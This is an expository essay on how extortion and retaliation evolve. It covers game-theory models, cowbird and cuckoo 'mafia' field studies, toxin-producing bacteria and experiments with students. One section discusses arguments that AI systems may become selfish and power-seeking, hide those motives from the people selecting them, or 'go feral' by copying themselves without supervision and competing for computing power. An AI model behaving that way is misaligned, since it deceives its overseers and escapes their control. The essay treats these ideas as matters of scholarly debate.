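Mice do just as well as retaliators in a population of retaliators, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Maynard Smith and Price still counted the retaliator as evolutionarily stable, but a tie does not meet the stricter definition they give later in the paper, because mice can increase by chance without selection acting against them. Once mice exceed about 7 percent of the population, prober-retaliators start to outscore retaliators. A real population always contains some young, sick or injured animals that behave like mice, so probers will usually have animals to exploit.

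Besides peace among retaliators, the figures in the table allow another stable outcome, in which a population of about 58 percent hawks and 42 percent bullies keeps out the other three types. Hawks and bullies both average 20.4 in this mix, while a rare mouse would average 19.5 and a rare retaliator only 11.4, because it keeps getting into fights with hawks. Retaliators can therefore keep aggressors out once they are common, but they have trouble spreading where aggressors are already established.

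Retaliation also requires surviving the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price found that hawks become stable when the chance of serious injury from one dangerous move rises from 10 to 90 percent, because whoever strikes first usually wins. Cheap destruction therefore favors aggressors if it disarms the victim, but it may favor retaliators if the victim can still strike back. Hawks also do best when retreating harms an animal as much as a serious injury, as it would if the animal fought only one battle in its life.

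The same paper covers standoffs in which nobody can get hurt and whoever waits longer wins the prize. No fixed limit on waiting is stable, because an opponent can always wait slightly longer. If the prize is worth v, the stable behavior is to choose a limit at random, where waiting to the limit would mean losing v on average. Each side then wins half the time and loses an average of v/2 by waiting, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize. Raiders in such a standoff with equally stubborn towns would gain nothing on average.

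### Threateners, payers and refusers

A hawk takes the prize for itself, so it resembles a conqueror more than an extortionist. A model of extortion needs agents that demand payment. In the following model, which is an illustration and not a published result, each agent has two traits: whether it makes threats, and whether it pays when threatened. Threateners always carry out a threat if the target refuses to pay. As in the earlier bargaining example, a threatener that carries out a threat destroys 60 of the target's holdings and loses 10 of its own, while a target that pays gives the threatener 25.

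As in that example, threats are profitable on average when more than about 29 percent of targets pay. If refusers also strike back and destroy 60 of the threatener's holdings, the threatener loses 70 per refusal instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 70/(25 + 70), or about 74 percent. Retaliation makes threats much less profitable, but it would not stop them in a population where four out of five targets pay.

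Whether so many targets pay depends on what threateners know about them. If threateners can't tell payers from refusers, they threaten both equally often. A payer loses 25 each time and a refuser loses 60, so payers become more common as long as any threateners remain. Unless the threateners die out before payers reach the threshold, the population ends up with everyone threatening and everyone paying.

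In that population each agent collects 25 and pays 25, so nobody is richer than they would be at peace, and everyone is poorer if torches cost anything. But an agent that stopped making threats would lose 25, and one that stopped paying would be 35 worse off. Threat-making can therefore persist without enriching the average threatener.

Now suppose that a threatener recognizes a refuser with probability w and leaves it alone when it does. A refuser then loses (1 − w) × 60 on average, which is less than 25 when

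w > 1 − 25/60

or about 58 percent. Above that level refusers displace payers, and threateners lose their income. With the same weapons and the same demand, the outcome depends on how visible the target's disposition is.

Even then, extortion doesn't necessarily disappear. Threateners can keep paying more attractive than refusing by demanding less than (1 − w) × 60. When they recognize 80 percent of refusers, that limit is 12, so a demand for 11 would work but a demand for 25 would not. Payers can also come back once threats stop, because payers and refusers then do equally well. Recognition also helps threateners, since they no longer lose 10 on each refuser they recognize. At 80 percent recognition, demanding 25 is profitable once payers exceed about 7 percent of the population, although the payers then start to decline again. Such a population would probably have recurring outbreaks of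 extortion.

Selection can also act on whether threateners carry out their threats. A bluffer makes the same demand but does nothing if the target refuses. It collects as much from payers as a real threatener does and saves 10 at each refusal, so bluffers displace real threateners if targets can't tell them apart. Once bluffers make more than 58 percent of all demands, a target that refuses loses less than 25 on average, and payers start to disappear.

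Maynard Smith and Price described a similar sequence in animals. The best response to a hawk is to run away, so an animal gains by faking uncontrollable rage. If most animals are faking, others gain by calling their bluff. A sign of real recklessness that others can't fake would then work better. They gave as a possible example the male elephant in musth, a periodic frenzy in which dark fluid runs down its face and other elephants avoid it. Extortion therefore does best when threateners can prove their resolve but targets can't.

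### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most published work on the evolution of extortion uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

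Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that one player, X, can force an unequal split on the other player, Y. X only has to remember the last round and cooperate with a suitable probability after each of its four possible outcomes. Whatever Y does, the average scores will then satisfy

(X's score − 1) = χ × (Y's score − 1)

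The 1 is each player's payoff when both always defect. The extortion factor, χ, is the ratio of X's gain above that payoff to Y's. Tit for tat is the fair case, in which χ equals 1.

To enforce a factor of 3, X can cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

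If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in an average of 7 out of 11 rounds. Y's average payoff is then 1.91 and X's is 3.73, so X gains 2.73 over mutual defection and Y gains 0.91. This is the best Y can do. Since the two gains move together, Y can't reduce X's gain without reducing its own.

Press and Dyson tested this against a Y that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its score. In all ten runs with a factor of 5, Y reached its maximum possible score, 1.59, while X got 3.94. X can't increase the factor without limit, because Y's reward for cooperating shrinks toward nothing as the factor grows.

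If Y understands the situation, it may refuse to cooperate, hurting both players in the hope that X will settle for a lower factor. As Press and Dyson note, this won't work if X has fixed its strategy and no longer reconsiders it. X's advantage thus comes from being unable or unwilling to adapt, which is another form of commitment.

In this game, Y can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting, so X can withhold the benefits of cooperation but can't destroy what Y already has. The results therefore apply more directly to threats to cut off trade than to threats to burn fields.

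### Winning every match and still dying out

Extortioners usually don't take over a population, even though an extortioner never scores less than its opponent. Adami and Hintze (2013) showed why in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. Two extortioners who meet each other average only 1 point per round, because neither will resume cooperating after both have defected. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and their average score falls.

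Adami and Hintze worked through an example that pits a related Press and Dyson strategy, which holds its opponent's score at 2, against Pavlov. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. The coercive strategy beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2 in every long match, but two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two coercers get 2 each. Pavlov players therefore score higher than coercers do against Pavlov, and the same against coercers, so the coercers die out whatever their initial share of the population. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

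An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to an agent in the threatener model that threatens others and refuses to give in to threats. If every agent did both, each would lose 60 as a target and 10 as a threatener in every round. Among such agents, one that made threats but also gave in to them would lose only 35, and one that gave in and made no threats would lose only 25. Threateners that give in to one another avoid the losses caused by refusal, so they could be much harder to displace than the extortioners in Press and Dyson's game.

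Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners can coexist with agents that always cooperate. Extortion spreads only up to a point, because extortioners need enough victims. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 3, and the extortion factor is 3, the mixture is in balance when a third of the population are extortioners. Other strategies can invade this mixture, however. In simulations of larger populations, extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. They can drift into a population that always defects, because they do as well there as the defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift players can then take over from them.

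Extortioners would do better if they could recognize and cooperate with one another. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive strategy a tag that made this possible. The tagged strategy could displace agents that always defect if it started with more than 20 percent of the population, but it needed more than 69 percent against defectors that could also recognize and cooperate with their own kind. The advantage may not last, since victims can evolve to imitate the tag.

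A large tournament had a similar result. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019), 204 strategies played one another in matches of 2,000 turns. A strategy with an extortion factor of 2 won 85 percent of its matches but ranked 200th in average score, with 1.82 points a turn. It spent about 65 percent of its turns in mutual defection. The top strategy won only 23 percent of its matches but averaged 2.94 points a turn.

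The highest-scoring strategies still behaved extortionately toward many weak strategies, but they cooperated with other strong ones. Researchers had trained them for high scores and had not designed them to extort. Unconditional extortion did badly in the tournament, but these selective strategies could distinguish opponents likely to give in from those likely to refuse, as a successful threatener must in the earlier model.

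### Neighbors who copy and neighbors who calculate

In the models so far, any agent can meet any other. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) instead placed cooperators, defectors and extortioners on networks, where each agent dealt only with its neighbors. When agents copied successful neighbors, extortion did as poorly as in mixed populations. Extortioners died out wherever cooperators could survive, and defectors usually took over elsewhere.

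Cooperators, defectors and extortioners coexisted when each agent instead tended to switch to whichever strategy would earn it more against its current neighbors. Without extortioners, cooperators vanished once the benefit of receiving cooperation reached about 1.09 (a cooperator always gave up 1 less than that benefit). With extortioners present, cooperators survived at benefits of up to about 2 if the extortion factor was not too high.

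This happens because cooperating brings a positive payoff next to an extortioner but a negative one next to a defector. Small clusters of extortioners form by chance among the defectors, and some of their members would then earn more by cooperating. If there are no defectors, the two remaining types form a checkerboard pattern, so that extortioners are next to cooperators rather than each other.

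Extortion in these simulations therefore depended less on the network than on how agents changed their behavior. When agents copy whoever is successful, an extortioner loses the victims it depends on if they all copy it. Extortion can last when agents instead respond to their own circumstances, because they can settle into different roles, with one side of each relationship extorting the other.

### Slow populations and fast ones

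Extortioners also never meet each other when they and their victims belong to separate populations. Hilbe and colleagues give the examples of buyers and sellers, rulers and subjects, and animals and the microbes inside them. A successful ruler never has to play the subject to another ruler, so extortion loses its main weakness. However, once the victims have learned to cooperate, the extortioners can earn even more by always defecting, which removes the victims' reason to cooperate.

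Extortioners that change slowly avoid this temptation. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and symbionts that evolved at different speeds. At equal speeds, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion strategies and got more than 90 percent of the surplus. Biologists call the slower side's advantage the Red King effect.

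It works for the same reason that Press and Dyson's player can fix her strategy and go to lunch. If one side doesn't change its strategy, the other does best by adapting to it. A slow-changing institution might have this kind of advantage over victims who come and go quickly. The effect would also protect slow-changing refusers from threateners that adapt quickly, because the threateners would learn to leave them alone.

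### When only a few rivals remain

In a large population, evolution doesn't favor giving up resources to harm one rival, because thousands of others benefit too. With only a few rivals, the attacker can increase its share of the total. Suppose several agents hold 100 each, and one gives up 10 to destroy 60 of another's holdings. The attacker's share of what remains changes as follows.

| Number of agents | Attacker's share before | Attacker's share after |
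|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 33% | 39% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.7% |

The attack increases the attacker's share if there are fewer than 1 + d/c agents, where d is the damage done and c is what the attacker loses by attacking. With these numbers, that means fewer than seven agents. Biologists call harming others at one's own expense spite, and Hilbe and colleagues note that selection in small populations may produce it. The threshold at which their extortioners lose has a similar form. Win-stay, lose-shift always does better than an extortioner in direct competition if the population is larger than 1 + χ, which is four agents when the extortion factor χ is 3.

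A threatener with few rivals can more credibly threaten to burn a refuser's fields, because doing so leaves it better off relative to its rivals. But it would gain the same advantage by burning the fields of a target that had paid, so its promise to spare payers is no longer credible. A sensible target won't pay unless repeated payments are worth more to the threatener than the advantage from burning. Competition among a few agents can thus make destruction more likely without making extortion more profitable.

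Bystanders gain even more than the attacker. With three agents, the one that stays out of the fight increases its share from 33 to 43 percent without using any of its own resources. Each agent would prefer someone else to do the burning, which should discourage some attacks even in a small group.

### When the victims enforce the tribute

In a large population, punishing refusers has a similar problem. The threatener that burns the field bears the full burden of punishing, while all threateners benefit if other targets become more willing to pay. In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that a group can solve this problem with a "moralistic" strategy, which follows a rule and punishes both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy is evolutionarily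 stable once it is common. It can stabilize any behavior that puts the individual at a disadvantage, whether or not the behavior benefits the group.

Paying tribute could be such a behavior. In a hypothetical village of 20 people, everyone owes a chief 25. If someone doesn't pay, or doesn't help punish those who don't, each of the other 19 spends 0.5 to impose a loss of 3 on that person. Someone who refuses to pay saves 25 but loses 57. Someone who pays but won't punish saves only 0.5 and also loses 57. The chief needs hardly any force because the victims enforce the tribute themselves, and they rarely have to spend anything on punishment while everyone obeys.

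This kind of tribute would be hard to start. A single enforcer in a village of refusers would spend 9.5 to inflict a loss of 3 on each of them, far too little to make them pay 25. Some other process, such as conquest or a period of costly violence, would have to establish the custom first.

The same punishments could just as easily enforce a rule against paying. If each villager who gave in to raiders lost 57, it would no longer be worth paying 25 to save wheat worth 60. Boyd and Richerson's result thus gives no reason to expect tribute rather than refusal, but it does mean that either custom, once established, may long outlast the circumstances that produced it.

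### Will future agents compete in this way?

These models apply to the distant future only if agents still differ, pass on their dispositions, and gain or lose influence as a result. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming societies could support more people on the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win territorial conflicts, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease.

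Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong defensive advantage. If that future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. That chance is the product of the probabilities that each is absent, given that the previous ones are absent. With invented probabilities of 50, 70 and 60 percent, the minimum would be 21 percent. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility of such a future would require great confidence that at least one of the three will exist, but he doesn't argue for any particular figure.

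A defensive advantage protects unusual ways of life because people can ignore their competitors and still keep control of their own future. Assadi's example is the Andamanese hunter-gatherers, whom the ocean protected from farming peoples. But defense against conquest would not be enough if outsiders could still threaten destruction. Elsewhere in the paper, Assadi gives the example of North Korea, which has about one-twentieth of South Korea's GDP but much more than one-twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery that can bombard Seoul. People whom nobody can conquer may still have to adapt to competitors who can make such threats, so cheap destruction weakens the protection that a defensive advantage gives against selection.

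Selection also takes time. A disposition that grows 5 percent faster per generation than its rivals needs about 94 generations to go from 1 percent of a population to half. If every ten generations new technology changed which dispositions did best, this one would reach only about 1.6 percent before the first change. Assadi argues that rapid technological change currently prevents selection from finishing, but that selection may be able to finish if technology eventually stagnates. Advanced AI might also remove much of the variation that selection acts on. Assadi points out that AI systems could preserve values by error correction, need not age or die, and might be reset if their goals drifted.

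There is disagreement about whether selection will shape AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that they will meet biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants spread at different rates, and later generations resemble earlier ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish behavior, Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish AI systems that seek power.

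Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so aggression reduces fitness. They regard AI systems as domesticated in this sense as long as humans decide which ones to develop, release and discard. AI development also differs from natural selection because designers copy ideas across lineages and make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small, random ones.

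This reply weakens the argument that selfishness will arise by itself, but it is less reassuring about threats. Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. If threats bring in money or territory, those selecting the systems may want ones that are good at making threats. The important question is then whether extortion benefits the systems' owners, and the same models of threateners and payers apply to those owners.

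Hendrycks also suggests that an intelligent system could work out what its selectors want and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness first came from. That is a fair objection to the evolutionary explanation, but a deceptive system would be just as dangerous if its selfishness had another origin.

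Both sides agree that selection could be gravely dangerous among AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich add that even these systems might not undergo blind selection, because an intelligent agent could plan what its successors will be like. An agent that understood the threatener model could give its copies a visible policy of refusing to give in to threats before any threatener had appeared, but it could just as easily give them a visible policy of carrying out threats.

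## Evidence from animals and microbes

Brood parasites, birds that leave their eggs for other species to raise, are a good place to look for animals that can threaten to destroy what they cannot seize. A cuckoo can slip an egg into a magpie's nest, but it cannot force the magpie to spend weeks incubating the egg and feeding the chick, and the magpie may throw the egg out. The cuckoo can, however, easily wreck the nest. A host that keeps a foreign egg to save its own is giving in to a threat. If retaliating parasites leave more young than others as a result, the disposition to retaliate spreads.

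### The mafia hypothesis

Many host birds raise a brood parasite's chicks even when the parasite's eggs look nothing like their own. In 1979 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some do so because the parasite comes back to check on its egg and destroys the nest if the egg is gone. Kuznik (1997), in *Bullies of the Bird World*, quotes Zahavi's version of the parasite's message: "I am strong, and it is good for you to comply." Critics raised what amounts to the commitment problem, objecting that the parasite seems to gain nothing by spending effort on revenge when the ejected egg is already lost.

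Manuel Soler of the University of Granada and three colleagues tested the idea in southern Spain between 1990 and 1992. They removed the eggs of great spotted cuckoos from 29 magpie nests and left them in 28 others. Kuznik reports that 16 of the 29 nests (55 percent) were later completely destroyed, compared with 3 of the 28 (11 percent). Of the other 13 nests that had lost their cuckoo eggs, cuckoos had apparently damaged three, crows had ravaged one, and nine were untouched. The difference is large, but the crow attack shows that cuckoos were not the only animals able to reach the nests.

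Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, dealt with that problem by keeping other predators out. They studied brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in the nests of prothonotary warblers in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles that ordinary predators could rarely climb. The researchers could shut the cowbirds out at any time by narrowing the entrance hole from 44 millimeters, which admitted both species, to 32 millimeters, which admitted only the warblers. Because the warblers never eject cowbird eggs, the researchers removed the eggs.

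| Cowbird egg | Cowbird access | Nests | Share wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Throughout | 46 | 56% |
| Never laid | Throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Left in place | Throughout | 32 | 6% |
| Removed | Ended when incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| Never laid | None | 16 | 0% |

The nests in the fourth row also lost their cowbird eggs, yet all of them survived once cowbirds could no longer get in. This rules out the possibility that warblers abandon a nest just because someone has taken an egg from it.

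The warblers benefited from complying. Nests that lost their cowbird eggs produced 60 percent fewer warbler young than nests that kept them, although Hoover and Robinson followed only one nest per pair and so could not compare whole seasons. Wrecking nests seems to have benefited the cowbirds as well. Of 20 warblers that nested again after an attack, 17 (85 percent) had cowbird eggs in the new nest, compared with 36 percent of other nests begun in the same period.

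### Farming

The 20 percent in the second row needs another explanation, since those warblers hadn't rejected any eggs. A parasite that finds a nest too late, with the eggs half incubated or the chicks already hatched, can't use it. If it destroys the nest, the owners will often start again, and the parasite can lay in the replacement. Biologists call this farming. The parasite benefits from the destruction, but the host can't avoid it by agreeing to anything beforehand.

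Farming could also explain part of the supposed retaliation. Once the researchers had removed a cowbird's egg, the cowbird had nothing left in the nest to lose, and destroying it could give the cowbird a second chance to lay. If farming were the only cause, those nests should have fared about as well as nests that never had a cowbird egg, but they fared much worse. The gap between 56 and 20 percent is the main evidence for retaliation. It isn't quite conclusive, because a cowbird already knows where to find a nest it has laid in and may be more likely to farm it for that reason alone.

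Whichever account is right, the cowbird has an immediate interest in both carrying out its threat and keeping its promise, unlike the raiders in the bargaining examples. The raiders lose something by burning a refuser's field and are tempted to come back for more after a payment. The cowbird gains by wrecking the nest of a host that refuses, since it can lay there again, and by sparing the nest of a host that complies, since its own egg is inside. This makes the cowbird an impure case of extortion, because it has a reason to wreck the nest besides enforcing its threat.

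Recent field reports have mostly added to the evidence for farming. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* (Zhang, Santema and colleagues, 2024) describes footage of a common cuckoo in northeastern China throwing seven Daurian redstart chicks out of a nest in under a minute. Two days later the parents were building a new nest about 5 meters away, and within another week it held a cuckoo egg. The cuckoo probably gained nothing, because a predator raided the second nest during incubation.

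Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo Toward the Silver‐Eared Mesia*, filmed a large hawk-cuckoo removing all three chicks from a nest in about ten seconds. Another hawk-cuckoo carried off a chick of a different species, which crawled back to its nest and survived. Neither nest had held a cuckoo egg during the observations, so the cuckoos were not punishing the hosts for rejecting one. The most likely explanation is farming, in which a cuckoo destroys a nest so that the hosts will start another it can lay in, but this has not been established because nobody saw either cuckoo lay in a replacement nest.

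### When retaliation and acceptance evolve together

A parasite that retaliates can profit only if some hosts respond by giving in. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, modeled hosts that can change their behavior after an attack. When a host throws out a parasite's egg, ordinary parasites move on, while retaliators destroy the nest and lay in its replacement. Some hosts accept the first foreign egg. Others, called conditional accepters, throw it out but accept the next one if a retaliator destroys their nest. Hosts that always reject foreign eggs do no better than conditional accepters, and they do worse if there are any retaliators, because retaliators keep destroying their nests.

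A host that throws out the first egg avoids the cost n of raising a foreign chick, provided that an ordinary parasite laid it. If the egg came from a retaliator, the host ends up raising a chick anyway and also bears the cost r of a new clutch. Accepting at once is therefore better when the share of foreign eggs that come from retaliators exceeds

n / (n + r)

That share is one half if producing a new clutch takes as much effort as raising the chick, and a quarter if it takes three times as much.

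Retaliators may lay fewer eggs in a season than ordinary parasites, because checking on nests and wrecking them takes effort. If they lay three-quarters as many, the two kinds of parasite do equally well when half the hosts accept the first egg. Retaliators do better than ordinary parasites when fewer hosts accept it, since they can still get the others to accept a later egg, and worse when more hosts do, because their extra effort is mostly wasted.

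Neither population settles at this balance. When retaliators are rare, hosts do best to throw out the first egg. As that behavior spreads, retaliators multiply, and hosts do better to accept immediately. Once most hosts accept, ordinary parasites outbreed retaliators, and the cycle starts again. The swings can become so wide that one type may die out in a small population. For part of each cycle, an observer would see many hosts giving in and few wrecked nests.

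The same researchers ran simulations with a wider range of behavior, in which some parasites punished hosts but never returned to lay again, and others returned without having punished anyone. Both types stayed rare. According to *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, the Max Planck Society's account of this research, the two crucial conditions are that hosts can learn and that parasites visit the same nests more than once.

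The model does not fully explain how the arrangement starts. Hosts benefit from learning to give in only if retaliators are already common, and retaliators benefit only if hosts give in. Abou Chakra and her colleagues suggest that hosts may have become flexible for other reasons, such as defense against ordinary predators. Hauber (2014) recounts in *Mafia or Farmer?* an earlier suggestion that retaliation grew out of farming, the habit of wrecking nests that are too advanced to use. Parasites with that habit would have benefited from destroying nests even before hosts learned to give in.

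Hauber's own model nevertheless gives a very different result for the hosts. Predatory parasites always do better than peaceful ones unless the attack kills them, but hosts never gain by accepting. The disagreement comes down to what happens after the punishment. In Hauber's model, a host that has lost its nest can start again at no cost, and its new nest is no more likely than any other to receive a foreign egg. Suppose that parasites punish every rejection, that they lay in 40 percent of nests, and that raising a foreign chick costs a host half its brood. A punished host that keeps any second egg then expects

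0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8

of a normal brood, while accepting the first egg would have left it with 0.5.

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, object that a retaliator has to be especially likely to return to the host it has punished. The warbler experiment supports this. At the 85 percent return rate found there, the punished host in the example expects only about 0.58 of a brood, so accepting is better if laying a new clutch sets the host back by more than about 0.08 of a brood. If only some rejections were punished, the balance would shift back toward refusing.

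Their 2016 model also includes farmers, which wreck a nest before laying and do not return to punish a rejection. Farming can benefit the parasite in this model, but it does not lead hosts to accept foreign eggs, because only retaliation punishes rejection. Abou Chakra and her colleagues infer that where hosts accept, retaliators must be responsible. That inference holds only if throwing out an egg harms the host less than raising the chick. When a host often breaks or discards its own eggs by mistake, it accepts foreign ones in their model even without a threat.

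### How rare the behavior is

Nearly 100 bird species are brood parasites, according to the University of Illinois' *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, a notice about the warbler study. Experiments have found good evidence of retaliation in two of them, the great spotted cuckoo and the brown-headed cowbird. Pang and colleagues list reports of farming in six species besides the one they studied. More species may retaliate, since researchers have run few tests for it, which require removing eggs and then watching the nests. But even in those two species, the behavior doesn't appear everywhere. Kuznik mentions a search among great spotted cuckoos in Israel that found none.

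Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, looked for retaliation by cowbirds in records of dark-eyed juncos nesting at a Virginia field station. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests for unrelated reasons and left them in 46. If the local cowbirds were retaliating, the 116 nests should have done worse than the 46. Instead they did better, and were about as successful as nests that had never contained a cowbird egg.

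These juncos had little to gain by complying, however. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the cowbird egg produced even one young junco, and a junco that loses its whole brood to a cowbird chick has nothing left to protect. The study is good evidence against retaliation at this site, but it did not test the hypothesis under the conditions where it is most likely to hold.

The same reasoning excludes most common cuckoos. Zhang and colleagues point out that a common cuckoo chick usually throws all of the host's young out of the nest, so the cuckoo's parent cannot offer the host their safety in return for compliance. An earlier search for retaliation by common cuckoos in Japan found none, as one would expect.

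American robins and gray catbirds still reject cowbird eggs, which should be hard to keep doing if cowbirds routinely retaliated across North America. Turner and colleagues think that if the cowbirds that parasitize juncos retaliate at all, it may be only a few females that do. Cowbirds had lived alongside these juncos for only about 50 years, which may also have been too short a time for retaliation to evolve.

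### Bacteria that kill without threatening

Bacteria provide much better controlled evidence about when destruction is advantageous, although they don't make threats. Some strains of *E. coli* produce colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. A cell has to burst to release its colicin, so it dies too. Only a small fraction of the cells in a strain do this, and the rest carry a gene that protects them from the toxin. Making the toxin also slows the strain's growth. Whether colicin production spreads therefore depends on which cells get the food that the victims would have eaten.

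In 1981 Chao and Levin compared how toxin-producing bacteria compete with sensitive bacteria in two habitats. In well-mixed liquid, the toxin producers could displace the sensitive bacteria only if they were already common. When they were rare, their killing freed some food for all the cells in the flask, including the faster-growing sensitive ones. In soft agar, where each colony stays in one place, the toxin producers could spread even from small numbers, because their toxin cleared a zone around the colony and the colony got the food in that zone.

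A later experiment added a third strain, resistant to the toxin. The mutations that keep the toxin out also interfere with taking in nutrients, so the resistant cells grew more slowly than the sensitive ones, but still nearly twice as fast as the killers. Each strain could beat one of the others, as in rock–paper–scissors: killers poisoned sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrew resistant cells, and resistant cells outgrew killers.

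Researchers grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. On some plates, they preserved the pattern of the colonies when transferring them to fresh food each day. Patches of the three strains displaced one another across these plates, and all three survived. In shaken flasks, first the sensitive strain and then the killers fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The same happened on plates where the researchers scrambled the pattern at each transfer, so the losses in the flasks came from the mixing rather than the liquid.

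The killer cells in the flasks caused their own decline by wiping out the sensitive cells, the only strain that could hold the resistant cells back. *Evolution of Restraint* describes how local interaction can favor less aggressive competitors in such a community. Within a patch, a variant that displaces its victims faster will take over. But patches of such variants are more likely to disappear, and where the bacteria don't travel far, that loss falls mostly on the aggressive variant itself.

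These experiments bear on the first link of the argument and on whether destruction can be rewarded. They don't support the second link, because a killer cell cannot spare a sensitive cell in exchange for a concession. Killing benefits the killer here by removing a competitor for food, much as an attack can benefit an agent that has only a few rivals. The resistant strain also illustrates that when defense against destruction takes few enough resources, agents that defend themselves can displace those that live by destroying.

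### Local benefits and repeated contact

In both the birds and the bacteria, destruction spreads only if its benefits return to the destroyer or its relatives. A bacterial colony on agar takes over the ground it has cleared, and a cowbird lays in the nest that replaces the one it wrecked. If other cowbirds usually found that nest first, they would benefit instead, just as competitors do when bacteria kill in a shaken flask. Rival bands of raiders in one valley have the same problem unless each band controls its own territory. Hoover and Robinson note that nest boxes may be unusually easy for cowbirds to find and monitor, which could make both retaliation and farming more beneficial there than among hidden nests in the open.

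Extortion also requires a host that can change its behavior, whether by learning within a season or by evolving over many generations. The host must keep enough of its own young to make compliance worthwhile, and it must meet the same parasite, or one like it, again. Destruction alone requires none of these conditions, which may be why farming occurs in more species than retaliation.

### Threats without foresight

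In Abou Chakra's model, a conditional accepter gives in only after losing a nest, so the parasite has to carry out the punishment before it can benefit. People, unlike warblers, can be told of a punishment beforehand, so the person making the threat may never have to inflict it. Deliberate threateners could therefore succeed where retaliating would do a parasitic bird more harm than good, and the rarity of retaliation among birds is only weak evidence that extortion would be rare among people or other planners.

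Foresight also gives the target options that a warbler lacks. Warblers can't agree to reject every cowbird egg for a few seasons until retaliation stops benefiting cowbirds, and no warbler sacrifices a brood to protect its neighbors. A town can refuse to pay raiders, either to make retaliation unprofitable over time or to protect other towns. Unlike a raider, a cowbird doesn't have to decide whether to carry out its threat. If retaliation is an inherited habit, the bird is already committed to it through selection and will retaliate even when that does it no good.

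## Experiments with people and with AI models

A person can work out what they would gain by giving in to an extortioner and still refuse. Experiments have measured how often people do this, and more recent ones have tested AI models as both targets and threateners. Most of the results bear on the second link of the argument, that enough targets give in, and a few bear on the third, that giving in makes the disposition spread.

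### Students against programmed extortioners

Press and Dyson's extortioner relies on an opponent who does whatever earns the most. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people behave that way. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one of four computer programs. Two programs extorted, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They began by cooperating, always answered cooperation with cooperation and sometimes overlooked a defection, so they could not expect to finish ahead. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Against all four programs, a student would earn the most money by cooperating every round.

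The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory predicts. The harsher one earned 19.2 cents a round, while the students who faced it earned a little under 13. But a student who always cooperated would have earned about 19 cents a round, and the program would have earned about 37. By resisting, the students gave up about 6 cents a round and deprived the program of about 18.

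The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents, more than either extortionate program, although their opponents earned even more. If other players had copied whichever program earned the most, generosity would have spread rather than extortion.

Students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortioners and 68 percent against generous programs. A third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. Hilbe and his co-authors interpret this as punishment, and more than half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. A simpler habit of responding in kind could partly explain the difference, since students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise. Anyone with that habit would cooperate less with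 an extortioner, even without recognizing it as one.

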